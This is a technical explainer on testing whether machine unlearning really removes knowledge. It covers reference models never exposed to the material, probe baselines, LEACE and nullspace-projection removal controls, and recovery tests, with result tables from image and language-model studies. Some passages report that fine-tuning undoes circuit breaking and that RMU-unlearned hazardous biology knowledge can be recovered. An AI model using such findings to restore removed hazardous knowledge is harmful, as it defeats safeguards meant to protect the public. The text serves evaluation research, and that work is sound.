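| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
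| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The probe recognizes 45.1% of airplanes using the features of a network that never trained on them, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. The network learned features that distinguish birds, ships and the other classes, and some of these presumably help the probe pick out airplanes once it has seen labeled examples. From their description, Yong and colleagues seem to score the probe on its own training images. This probably matters little, because a single linear layer can't memorize much of a set of 50,000 images.

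All seven methods look like failures when compared with guessing, but compared with the retrained network, SCRUB is less than one point too high and POUR-P is 38 points too high. SCRUB trains the network to diverge from the original network on the class to forget and match it on the rest. UNSIR, which damages the weights with noise and then repairs them, is only 9 points above the reference, but the last column shows that its probe can no longer identify most of the other classes either. Its low score on airplanes comes from general damage, so a reference comparison also needs to test items the model was supposed to keep.

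A linear probe can give the same score to two networks with quite different internal representations, so the near tie between SCRUB and the retrained network does not show that they represent images similarly. Yong and colleagues compare networks with centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks match in which images they represent as similar, with 1 for a full match. On airplanes, retrained networks average 0.800 with one another, while SCRUB averages 0.517 with them.

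They also retrain the network ten times with different seeds, and use the spread among the results to decide what counts as unusual. For airplanes, the similarity between retrained networks ranges from 0.777 to 0.836. An eleventh retrained network fell within the expected range on five of their six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, so even a network that never saw the material can look slightly off on one measure. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence of a mismatch with retraining, but do not treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting. They report the probe's 45.1% without such a range, so it isn't clear whether 49.4% for Boundary Shrink is meaningfully higher.

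The reference also provides a baseline for tests that try to restore what a network has lost. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned both retrained and unlearned networks on five images of the forgotten class, aiming for 90% accuracy on new images of that class. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that target, after 44 to 48 passes over the data. Networks unlearned with SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. Since networks that had never seen an airplane could also reach the target, the evidence that SSD left something behind is the difference in speed.

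Reference scores can differ widely between studies. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) also removed one class from CIFAR-10 and trained probes on the networks. The probe recognized 77.4% of the missing class in the retrained network, against 94.0% in the original. The retrained network's score is 32 points higher than the reference from Yong and colleagues, who started their networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and trained their probes for only ten passes at a low learning rate. Either choice could affect the score, and the two tables don't show which one did. A researcher who borrowed a reference value from another study could be wrong by more than the effect being measured.

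Comparison with the retrained network changes the conclusion for some methods. Gao and colleagues conclude that several methods, including NegGrad+ and SCRUB, suppress the network's answers while leaving its features "highly discriminative". But on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the probe recognizes 67.1% of the class after NegGrad+ and 74.8% after SCRUB, both below the 77.4% for the retrained network. The conclusion holds better for Random Label and SalUn, two methods that train on wrong labels, where the probe recognizes about 92.5%.

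When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe recognized 85.2% of that class using the retrained reference network and 75.0% using the original network, which had trained on it. A probe test on that class can't measure retention, because training on the class did not raise the score. When they removed ten classes, the reference scored 60.9% and the original 75.9%, which made the test usable again. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, with a reference score of 67.3% after they removed three classes instead of one. This is plausibly because a network trained on fewer classes learns fewer features that happen to suit the missing ones.

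Something similar should happen in language models. Removing one narrow topic leaves related topics in the training data, and these may support a high probe score on the missing topic. If a whole field is removed, those related topics are gone too. The percentages from the image studies don't transfer, though. The probes in those studies train on many labeled images of the forgotten class, whereas a probe for chemistry questions normally trains on other questions and has to find a general sign of correctness. Individual facts are also more arbitrary than classes of objects. An airplane shares visible features with a bird, but the year a compound was first made may not follow from anything else a model has read. For isolated facts, the reference score should be closer to chance than it was for airplanes.

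### Imitating a model that never memorized

A model that never saw the target material can also serve as the teacher in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. One might expect the student to end up like a model that never saw the material either. Rupa and Andy tested this on a language model with four layers and about 810,000 parameters, small enough for them to train a counterpart without the material.

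The original model learned fixed continuations for nine prefixes, and Rupa and Andy gave it nine more prefixes as controls. The teacher has the same architecture but a different random seed. It trained on all eighteen prefixes with a newly sampled continuation in each pass through the data, so it had no fixed string to memorize. This carefully matches exposure, because the teacher trained on the same prefixes as the original and lacks only the memorized strings. The student began as a copy of the original and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on data that never contained those strings.

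The student seemed to have forgotten the memorized strings, judging by its output. Its probability of producing them fell from 0.978 to 0.000026, while its ability to predict new text barely changed. Rupa and Andy then trained probes to separate memorized prefixes from controls and tested each probe on prefixes left out of its training.

| Depth | Original | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
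| 1 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.533 |

The teacher's best score, 0.661, is at the embedding layer, where the probe has only the tokens. The wording of the prefixes can therefore account for about that much. The student's best score is 0.922, which is 0.261 higher. The gap is larger when the models are compared at the same depth, at 0.333 for depth 3 and 0.384 for depth 4. Comparing best scores is more cautious when the researcher picks the layer by its score, while comparing depth by depth shows where the trace is. In both comparisons, the student scores far above the teacher, and its scores are much closer to those of the model it started from.

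Without the teacher, the drop from 1.000 to 0.922 would be hard to interpret, since a clean model might also have scored 0.9. But the experiment has only nine memorized strings and one teacher, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A second clean model, trained to imitate the teacher in the same way, would show how much imitation changes a probe score. The probe detects that the student still treats once-memorized prefixes differently from the others, but it doesn't recover the strings.

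### Models pretrained on filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* applies the same idea to much larger language models. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove dual-use biology. All have the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, a larger relative of the Pythia-70M model used in the license experiments.

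The filter uses key terms that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. It flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% in a later training stage with more scientific text. In the weak version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents from the later stage and deletes only those it classifies as being about the hazardous topics, which removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

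Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models saw a small share of their documents twice to reach that total. This is the right choice for a reference because it keeps the amount of training equal and changes only what the model reads.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and worse on questions about hazardous biology. When the researchers had the models rate each answer separately, the filtered models performed at chance. When the models saw all four options together, the filtered models did better than models treated with circuit breaking. Developers apply circuit breaking after ordinary training to make a model's activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. The treated models had been trained on the biology, yet they scored lower than models that never were, so circuit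 breaking must have suppressed something besides knowledge of the biology, perhaps the ability to handle this kind of question on this topic. An auditor who used chance as the baseline would count the lower score as better forgetting.

If the filtered models held the biology in a hidden form, a little further training should bring it out. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the biology itself, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. They could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they had the reading skills to use the information and lacked only the facts.

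In the same paper, the researchers added false biology texts to the training data, expecting this to weaken the models' knowledge further. Fine-tuning filtered models on these texts often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology-flavored text made the models familiar enough with the concepts to exploit weaknesses in the questions. A reference model's score may therefore differ from another model's because one has read more text on the subject, even if neither has read the correct facts.

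The filter also removes some harmless documents and misses some hazardous ones. Many documents with two flagged terms are ordinary biology, and the classifier in the weak version kept many of the documents that the strong version deleted. If the target is only hazardous biology, a strongly filtered model also lacks some permitted knowledge, so its reference score is too low and retention looks greater than it is. Documents that describe a hazardous method in everyday words, or that contain only one flagged term, pass the filter. The model learns from them, which makes its reference score too high and retention look smaller than it is.

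EleutherAI and its partners released the models and the training data, including models that combine filtering with circuit breaking, and suggest using the collection to study unlearning methods. In a probe test, the unfiltered model could serve as the original, an unlearned version of it as the tested model and the filtered model as the reference, with the same probe recipe for all three. Circuit breaking would be especially informative to test, because it is meant to erase information that a linear rule could extract, and the paper's main results come from the models' answers rather than from probes. The filtered models wouldn't be a valid reference for Llama or any other model family, since a different architecture and training set would change the score for reasons unrelated to biology.

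### Invented facts with some held out

Researchers who can't pretrain a model can invent the target material. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, uses facts about fictional authors. Xu and colleagues follow its design in their own tests. They generate two sets of invented texts, one to forget and one to keep, and fine-tune a copy of an existing model on both. They fine-tune a second copy, which they call the retain model, on only the set to keep, and use it as the reference. The unlearning method has to make the first copy behave like the second.

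Both copies start from the same weights, so their architecture and pretraining match, but the researcher still has to match the fine-tuning. The first copy sees more text, so the second should either take extra steps or train on additional invented texts that the test doesn't use. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds also helps, because a small set of texts can have very different effects depending on the order in which the model sees them. A good approach is to train the probe on questions about the authors to keep, whom both copies know, and test it on questions about the authors to forget.

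Inventing the facts greatly reduces the risk that the base model has already learned them. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their texts about private individuals, copyrighted works and harmful topics, partly to reduce overlap with pretraining data. The two invented sets can still overlap with each other. If a text to keep mentions an author from the other set, the reference model learns something it shouldn't.

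Finding this kind of overlap automatically is difficult. Xu and colleagues face a related problem when deletion requests repeat one another. They note that two sentences can have nearly identical wording but contain different private facts, such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob". Their filter therefore compares texts by similarity first, and for similar ones checks how much the model's loss on the request changes when the passage is left out. A search for leaks also has the opposite problem if its similarity threshold is high, because it misses facts stated in quite different words.

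A bigger concern is that results on invented facts may not apply to knowledge from pretraining. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, the probe for naturally memorized texts did not detect a string that the model had learned quickly through fine-tuning. A method that erases facts about invented authors, and a probe that confirms the erasure, could both behave differently on facts that appeared in thousands of training documents.

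### The same model before it learned the rule

When researchers teach a model something themselves, they can use the version from before as the reference. In 2024 a researcher tried this with an invented rule on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained a made-up user profile, with fields such as gender, age, education, employment and premium account status, and asked the model to explain a topic. If the profile met certain conditions, the model had to include the word "surprise" or a closely related word in its explanation. The conditions formed a decision tree, which checks one field at a time and uses each result to choose the next. The researcher chose a complicated rule because a probe would be unlikely to predict its result almost perfectly unless the model was computing it.

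The experiment had four stages:

1. Before the model learned the rule, a probe on the hidden state at the start of the answer predicted whether a profile met the conditions with 74% accuracy at the best layer. Half the profiles met them, so guessing would give 50%.
2. The researcher fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples. It then followed the rule in about 99% of test cases, and the probe reached 100% accuracy from layer 13.
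3. The researcher fine-tuned the model again, this time only on ordinary explanations, whatever the profile. The model practically stopped using the word, but the probe still scored about 90%.
4. After 10,000 of these ordinary examples, the probe's average accuracy over two runs was about 85% at layer 13.

With 500 test profiles, the standard error is about 2 points at 74% and 1.3 points at 90%, so sampling error can't explain the differences. Training the behavior away did not return the model to where it started. In the third stage the probe is 40 points above chance, but 24 of those points were there before the model was trained on the rule.

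The 74% baseline arises because the model already represents the user's attributes. A probe for gender, one of the fields the rule depends on, reached 100% accuracy at several layers. Suppose a simpler rule requires men to be employed and everyone else to have a premium account, and all eight combinations of gender, employment and account type are equally common. No linear combination of the three fields reproduces this rule exactly, but one with the right weights gets seven of the eight combinations right. A linear probe could therefore score 87.5% on a model that represents the fields separately and has never learned the rule.

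For this reason the researcher was unsure what the 90% meant. The model might still compute the whole rule, with some noise in how it represents the result. It might have lost the rule but kept some of its branches, each of which predicts the label fairly well. Or the first round of training might have made certain fields easier to extract, and the probe then combined them itself. The researcher probed for individual fields and branches, found the results messy, and judged the experiment uninformative and its design weak. That seems too harsh on the comparison with the reference, which showed that the tested model was plainly different from the model before training, although the experiment doesn't show what the tested model retained.

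In hindsight, the researcher wished they had used fields with no prior meaning, such as random ID numbers or arbitrary yes-or-no properties. Llama 3 had presumably already learned to process age and gender, and to different degrees, which made the baseline hard to interpret. Arbitrary properties would remove that difference. The baseline might still not fall to 50%, because the model would still read the properties in the prompt and a probe might combine them, so the researcher would have to measure the new baseline too.

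The design also lacked a control for the training itself, because the reference was the model before any fine-tuning, while the tested model had been fine-tuned on more than 100,000 examples full of user profiles. A fairer reference would be a copy fine-tuned first on the same number of profiles and explanations, with the word "surprise" assigned at random, and then on the same ordinary explanations. If a probe on that copy also scored 85%, the extra accuracy would come from practice with user profiles rather than from the rule.

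Leaks through paraphrases are a problem for real facts but not for a rule invented for the experiment. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on true facts and uses the earlier version as the reference, that version may have learned many of them in pretraining, and the difference between the two versions will understate what the model knows.

### A model whose training data end before the event

An older model can't have read about an event that happened after its developer stopped collecting training data, so it can be a reference for questions about, for example, an election result or the plot of a new novel. If the older model is already public, researchers don't need to train a reference model.

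Newer models are hard to match with older ones because they usually differ in size, architecture, and the amount and quality of their training data. Researchers can estimate the effect of these differences by also testing both models on events that could appear in both models' training data. Suppose a probe scores 60% on the newer model and 35% on the older one for questions about the recent event, and 70% and 60% for questions about older events. The newer model has a general advantage of about 10 points, so only 15 of the 25 points can be attributed to exposure. This subtraction assumes that the general advantage is the same for both groups of questions, which is doubtful if one group is much harder. A developer can get a closer match by saving a copy of a model just before adding the new data and comparing it with the same model afterwards, although the later version will have had more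 training.

A model may have seen material from after its published cutoff date. Developers may fine-tune a model on text newer than its pretraining data, and web pages can carry an old date but contain later edits. Some information about an event also exists before it happens. Polls often indicate the winner of an election, and a publisher's announcement may summarize the plot of a novel. Any probe accuracy the reference gains from this information belongs in the zero point, because a model could gain it without exposure to the event.

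Researchers can also keep the tested model and ask it about material it can't have seen. The probe's score on that material estimates how well the probe does when the model hasn't been exposed to the answers. This method needs only one model, but the unseen questions must match the others in format and difficulty.

### What the Harry Potter probes could not show

Lynch and colleagues had only the original Llama 2 7B Chat and its unlearned version, with no unexposed model. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the books, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The questions came in an easy form and a hard form, whose wrong answers were more plausible and more closely related to the books. They trained probes at every layer of both models to pick the correct answer from the hidden state at the last token.

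On easy questions, the probes did about equally well on the unlearned and original models, and on both they beat the original model's own answers. On hard questions, the probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model than on the original, but on both they still beat the original model's answers. Lynch and colleagues used only the models' own answers as baselines.

Beating those baselines shows only that a trained classifier can answer more questions correctly than the model does, not how well it would do on a model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter. Suppose the probes scored 90% on the easy questions for both models. If they would also score 55% on an unexposed model, the unlearned model kept nearly everything that exposure had added. If they would score 88%, the easy questions could hardly detect any loss, so equal scores would not show that the unlearned model had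 kept its knowledge. The second case is a real possibility because the wrong answers in the easy questions were less plausible and less related to the books.

The reference would matter even more for the hard questions, where it could change the conclusion about how well unlearning worked. With invented scores of 80% for the original model and 74% for the unlearned one, a reference at 50% would mean that unlearning removed 6 of the 30 points that exposure had added. A reference at 70% would mean that it removed 6 of 10.

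Lynch and colleagues also tried an unsupervised probe, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives consistent answers to pairs of contrasting statements. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "correct". On easy questions, this probe also did about equally well on both models, although its accuracy on the unlearned model was much lower at some layers. On hard questions, it barely matched the models' own answers. Some of the supervised probes' advantage may therefore have come from training on labeled trivia. This is weak evidence, though, because this kind of unsupervised probe is known to pick up features other than correctness.

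A true reference model would be hard to make for the Harry Potter books. Removing the seven novels from the training data would leave film reviews, fan fiction, encyclopedia articles and many passing references. Even for unlearning, it is unclear what counts as knowledge of Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model had also become less familiar with the making of the films and with English mythology, and only the first is plainly about Harry Potter.

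GPT-4 could instead have written trivia in the same two forms about an invented fantasy series, with a plot and characters as detailed as Rowling's. The same kind of probe could then have been used to answer it from Llama 2's hidden states. Its score would have estimated how often a probe can choose the right answer about a fantasy series absent from the model's training data.

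## Controls in which the information has been removed

A removal control tests whether a probe's score would drop if the information disappeared from the tested model. A never-exposed reference doesn't test this, since it only shows how a probe scores on a model that never had the target material. For a removal control, researchers remove the information about the label from the tested model's hidden states, then train and test the probe again with the same questions and settings. If the probe works as intended, its score falls to chance.

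If the score in the invented chemistry case falls from 41% to 25%, the 41% depended on information in the hidden states, and the probe can detect when that information has been removed. If the score fell only to 34%, the researcher would look for a fault, such as an uneven answer key or a removal method that left much of the information in place.

A removal control can't replace a reference model that was never exposed to the information, because the control removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the answer, including general chemistry knowledge and clues in the wording. The fall in probe accuracy from 41% to 25% would be the same whether an unexposed model scored 26% or 39%.

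### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced a widely used removal method, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out* (2020). For a label with two values it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
2. Delete the part of every hidden state that lies along ŵ, replacing h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. The classifier's weights now give every item the same score.
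3. Train a new classifier on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because many directions can each partially predict the label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe word vectors, in which "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". Before removal, a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

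The method also removes a lot besides the label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, applied it to part-of-speech tags in BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common tag. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a single projection that deletes the direction joining the average vectors of the two classes. It removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds and changed the rest of the word vectors less.

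### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

Belrose and colleagues prove that the hidden states give a linear probe no advantage over a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state.

With two labels, the probe gives each item the score w·h + b, where h is the item's hidden state. The average score of a class is w·μ + b, where μ is the average hidden state of that class. If both classes have the same μ, they have the same average score for any w and b.

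The second step relies on the fact that cross-entropy, the loss that probes are usually trained to minimize, is convex. This means that the loss at an average score is never higher than the average of the losses. Suppose two correct answers get scores of 3 and −1. Their losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. If both got the average score of 1, each would have a loss of 0.31. Replacing every score with its class average therefore never increases the probe's average loss. When the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every item the same score, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

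The converse holds because, if the averages differed, shifting the weights slightly toward the difference would lower the loss. The averages are equal exactly when each number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label, which is easy to check.

### The closed-form method

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, satisfies this condition in one calculation:

r(h) = h − S⁺QS(h − μ)

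μ is the average of all the hidden states. S is a whitening matrix, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Q keeps only the directions in which the whitened states vary together with the label. S⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original hidden state. Q keeps at most one direction with two labels and at most three with four answer options. For BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, it kept 17.

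Many edits would make the class averages equal. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE has the smallest average squared change of any such edit that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant. Whitening makes this possible. In an example adapted from theirs, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. The second is the first plus 1 for correct answers and minus 1 for incorrect ones. Deleting the direction between the class averages sets the second number to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, an average squared change of 1, which keeps the part unrelated to the label.

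Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT's representations of short biographies. It was the only one of three methods to bring a linear classifier's accuracy on gender down to chance with a small edit. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a probe has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using six items whose hidden states hold two numbers each.

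| Label | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 1 | −2 |
| Incorrect | −1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | 0 |

The average hidden state is (1, 0) for correct answers and (−1, 0) for incorrect ones. A probe that uses the first number gets every item right. Both numbers have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so whitening changes nothing, and LEACE sets the first number to zero.

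Both classes now average (0, 0). A probe trained with cross-entropy ends up with a weight of zero and gives all six items the same answer, so it scores 50%. The second number is still distributed differently in the two classes. A rule that labels an item correct when the second number is above 0.5 gets five of the six right, or 83%. Ranking the items by the second number gives an AUROC of 0.67, since a correct answer outranks an incorrect one in six of nine pairs. A rule that labels an item correct when the second number is far from zero in either direction gets all six right.

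The LEACE theorem covers convex losses, and neither accuracy nor AUROC is one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC. Ravfogel and colleagues define successful removal by accuracy, so LEACE does not quite guarantee removal in their sense. A researcher who runs LEACE as a control should train the probe as before and expect a constant answer, though a hand-picked cutoff may do better.

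### Removing a random direction

Almost any change to a network's activations makes the network worse at something, so a drop in score after removal might reflect general damage. To rule this out, researchers remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and measure the score again. In the six-item example, the probe's score drops only if the removed direction is close to the label's own direction. Removing the second number leaves the probe at 100%, and so does removing the diagonal direction (1, 1), because the difference between the two numbers still separates the classes.

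In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction, so removing one random direction should barely affect the probe. If doing so lowered the probe's score by several points, the score would be too fragile to interpret. But removing 360 random directions from BERT's 768 would delete on average 47% of the squared length of any given direction, so results from a method that removes hundreds of directions are hard to interpret even with random removal as a control.

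Removing the same number of directions doesn't necessarily change the hidden states by the same amount. Hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, and the label's direction may be one along which they vary a lot. A stricter control would also match the average distance that the hidden states move.

Belrose and colleagues show how much the control adds by removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They then measured the models' text prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL, an earlier removal method, also makes the class averages equal but does not account for correlations between the numbers in the hidden state.

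| What they removed | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Everything but word frequency | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random removal did almost nothing, so the loss under LEACE comes from the particular directions it removed. SAL damaged other information too, so it would have made part of speech look much more important than LEACE did. LEACE probably also does some unintended damage, because both Pythia models did worse after it than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make a model worse than one that never used it, so the edit probably also produced internal states that the later layers couldn't handle.

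### Where the guarantee stops

LEACE prevents only linear probes from recovering the erased information. The neural network that recovered gender with 85% accuracy was a nonlinear probe. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe would also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the label in something like encrypted form.

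A model's later layers can also use information nonlinearly. In the six-item example, a later layer could compute the size of the second number and output it as a new number, which a linear probe could then use. The guarantee therefore applies only at the layer where the researcher ran the removal. To cover the whole model, Belrose and colleagues remove the information at the first layer, pass the edited states to the next layer, and fit a new removal on the states that result.

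The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of items. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across a whole set of biographies and still predict it among the nurses. Similarly, a probe could score at chance over all the chemistry questions but succeed on those about a single compound. Rewording the questions can also change what a probe decodes.

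The choice of items used to fit the removal also matters. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal on the items used to fit it. If the probe is trained on those same items, it learns a constant answer, so the control will give a chance score even if the test items still differ by class.

Fitting the removal on the training and test items together is worse, because it can push the score below chance. Suppose there are three pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and after removal the correct answer's value along some direction minus the incorrect answer's is +2, −1 and −1. These differences sum to zero because the removal made the class averages equal. If the researcher leaves out the first pair, the other two have an average difference of −1, so the probe learns that correct answers score lower and gets the first pair wrong. Leaving out either of the other pairs gives an average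 of +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. The same would happen with random activations. Fitting the removal on a separate set of items avoids both problems.

### From "at chance" to "gone"

These controls show that a probe can fall to chance when someone deliberately removes linear information. They don't justify the reverse inference, which auditors often want to make, that a probe at chance means the knowledge is gone. For example, the 2024 paper that introduced RMU and the WMDP benchmark reported that linear probes on an unlearned model scored near chance on the benchmark's questions. But RMU scrambles the hidden states when the input is hazardous, so the result shows only that the answer doesn't reach the probe in a linear form. The weights could still hold the facts. Deeb and Roger note that probes on these models don't reach high accuracy, although attackers can still get the hazardous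 answers with carefully written prompts.

They also test the weights more directly, starting from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that the true date were 1949, and that the model had learned and then unlearned that date instead. If unlearning worked, the two resulting sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

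where θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give almost no help in guessing one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model again on a random part of these facts.
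4. Test it on the rest, which played no part in the new training.

The test requires the training facts to be independent of the test facts. Otherwise, the model might relearn test facts included in the new training or deduce them from hints in the training facts. When the facts are independent, a gain in accuracy on the test facts must come from information already in the weights.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions that meet this condition to different degrees. The first asked for the years of twentieth-century events. The second came from WMDP, where they removed questions that shared a fact or a template, leaving 785 of 3,260. The third contained general exam questions, which they split by broad subject into ten groups so that training on some subjects would not help with others. The fourth paired random names with random birth years. It meets the condition best, but they had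 to teach the model the birthdays before unlearning them, and facts learned in quick fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

They also ran the recovery test on a reference model that had never seen the birthdays. Training it on some birthdays never raised its accuracy on the others above 31.2%. Chance is 25%, and with 157 questions in a test set the standard error is 3.5 points, so the best of several runs could easily reach 31% by luck.

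The main experiment used three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B. The strength of each method was set so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. After the new training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts was above 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training, for every method and every set of questions. The same test on the RMU model released by its developers, which is based on the open model Zephyr 7B, recovered most of the accuracy that RMU had taken away.

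The 88% overstates the recovery somewhat, because the ratio doesn't subtract chance. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model recovered to 62%, the ratio would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 82% of the original's accuracy above chance. A model that had lost all of the knowledge and was guessing at 25% would still get a ratio of 36%. The results are high enough that subtracting chance wouldn't change the conclusion.

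Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect hidden facts that are certainly there. They taught a model a set of birthdays to 98% accuracy, then suppressed its answers without changing the layers that held the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 32%, and the recovery test brought it back to 92%.

As with the probe, if the recovery test finds nothing, that doesn't show the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts if each one is suppressed in a different part of the model, because recovering some would not recover the others. The test also can't cover skills, such as writing code, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

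### When the probe score doesn't move

Rupa and Andy found the opposite mismatch, in which unlearning changes a model's behavior but the probe's score stays high. They also ran a removal control on a small test model that had memorized a secret. When they zeroed the embeddings of the secret's tokens, the secret's probability fell by more than five orders of magnitude and the probe's score fell to exactly 0.500, so this probe can detect when the information is absent.

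They then compared unlearning methods on Pythia-70M, using the memorized licenses and other texts. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the texts, and IDK trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. PGA, their own method, trains the model against the probe. Recall suppression is the fall in the log-probability of the memorized texts, in nats. A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts new text.

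| Method | Recall suppression (nats) | Perplexity on new text | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 216 | 1.000 |

Recall suppression varies over three orders of magnitude, while the probe's accuracy ranges only from 0.857 to 1.000. The three accuracies equal 12/14, 13/14 and 14/14, as they would if the probe were tested on seven texts and seven controls, so the gap between RMU and the original model may be a single text.

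In the gradient ascent row, the model can hardly predict English any more, yet the probe separates memorized texts from controls as well as before. The model may still represent the texts as familiar, or the probe may be picking up differences in wording, which survive because the model still has to process the words. A Pythia-70M retrained without these texts would help to decide between these explanations.

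The figure of 0.929 is also the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label null for Pythia-70M, but that null takes the highest accuracy over several depths, while the table gives the accuracy at one depth. A null for one depth would generally be lower, so readings in the table that don't exceed 0.929 could still be better than chance. As a rough guide, if both texts in a pair were always classified correctly or incorrectly together, an uninformed probe would score 0.857 or higher at a single depth 12.5% of the time and 1.000 about 1.6% of the time. RMU's 0.857 is therefore inconclusive, and the other results are somewhat more convincing.

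### Scores below chance

The perfect score for PGA comes from a probe that got every text wrong. Its raw accuracy at the last layer was 0.000. Rupa and Andy report orientation-corrected accuracy instead, defined as

corrected accuracy = max(a, 1 − a)

where a is the raw accuracy. Reversing the probe's answers makes them all right, so 0.000 becomes 1.000.

An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, treated scores below chance as a sign of successful removal. According to its subtitle, the method erased the memorization signature "below chance", and the paper described the inverted predictions on the small test model as "a stronger erasure than mere randomization". The current version gives both figures for four models.

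| Model | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.417 | 0.583 |

The figure for Pythia-70M differs from the 0.000 above because it comes from a different version of the probe and averages four training runs. The correction matters least for Mistral-7B, where the probe had only five texts. In five coin tosses, the more common side makes up 0.688 of the tosses on average, so 0.583 is not evidence that information remains at those layers. At the layer where the probe did best on Mistral-7B, however, the corrected accuracy was still 0.881.

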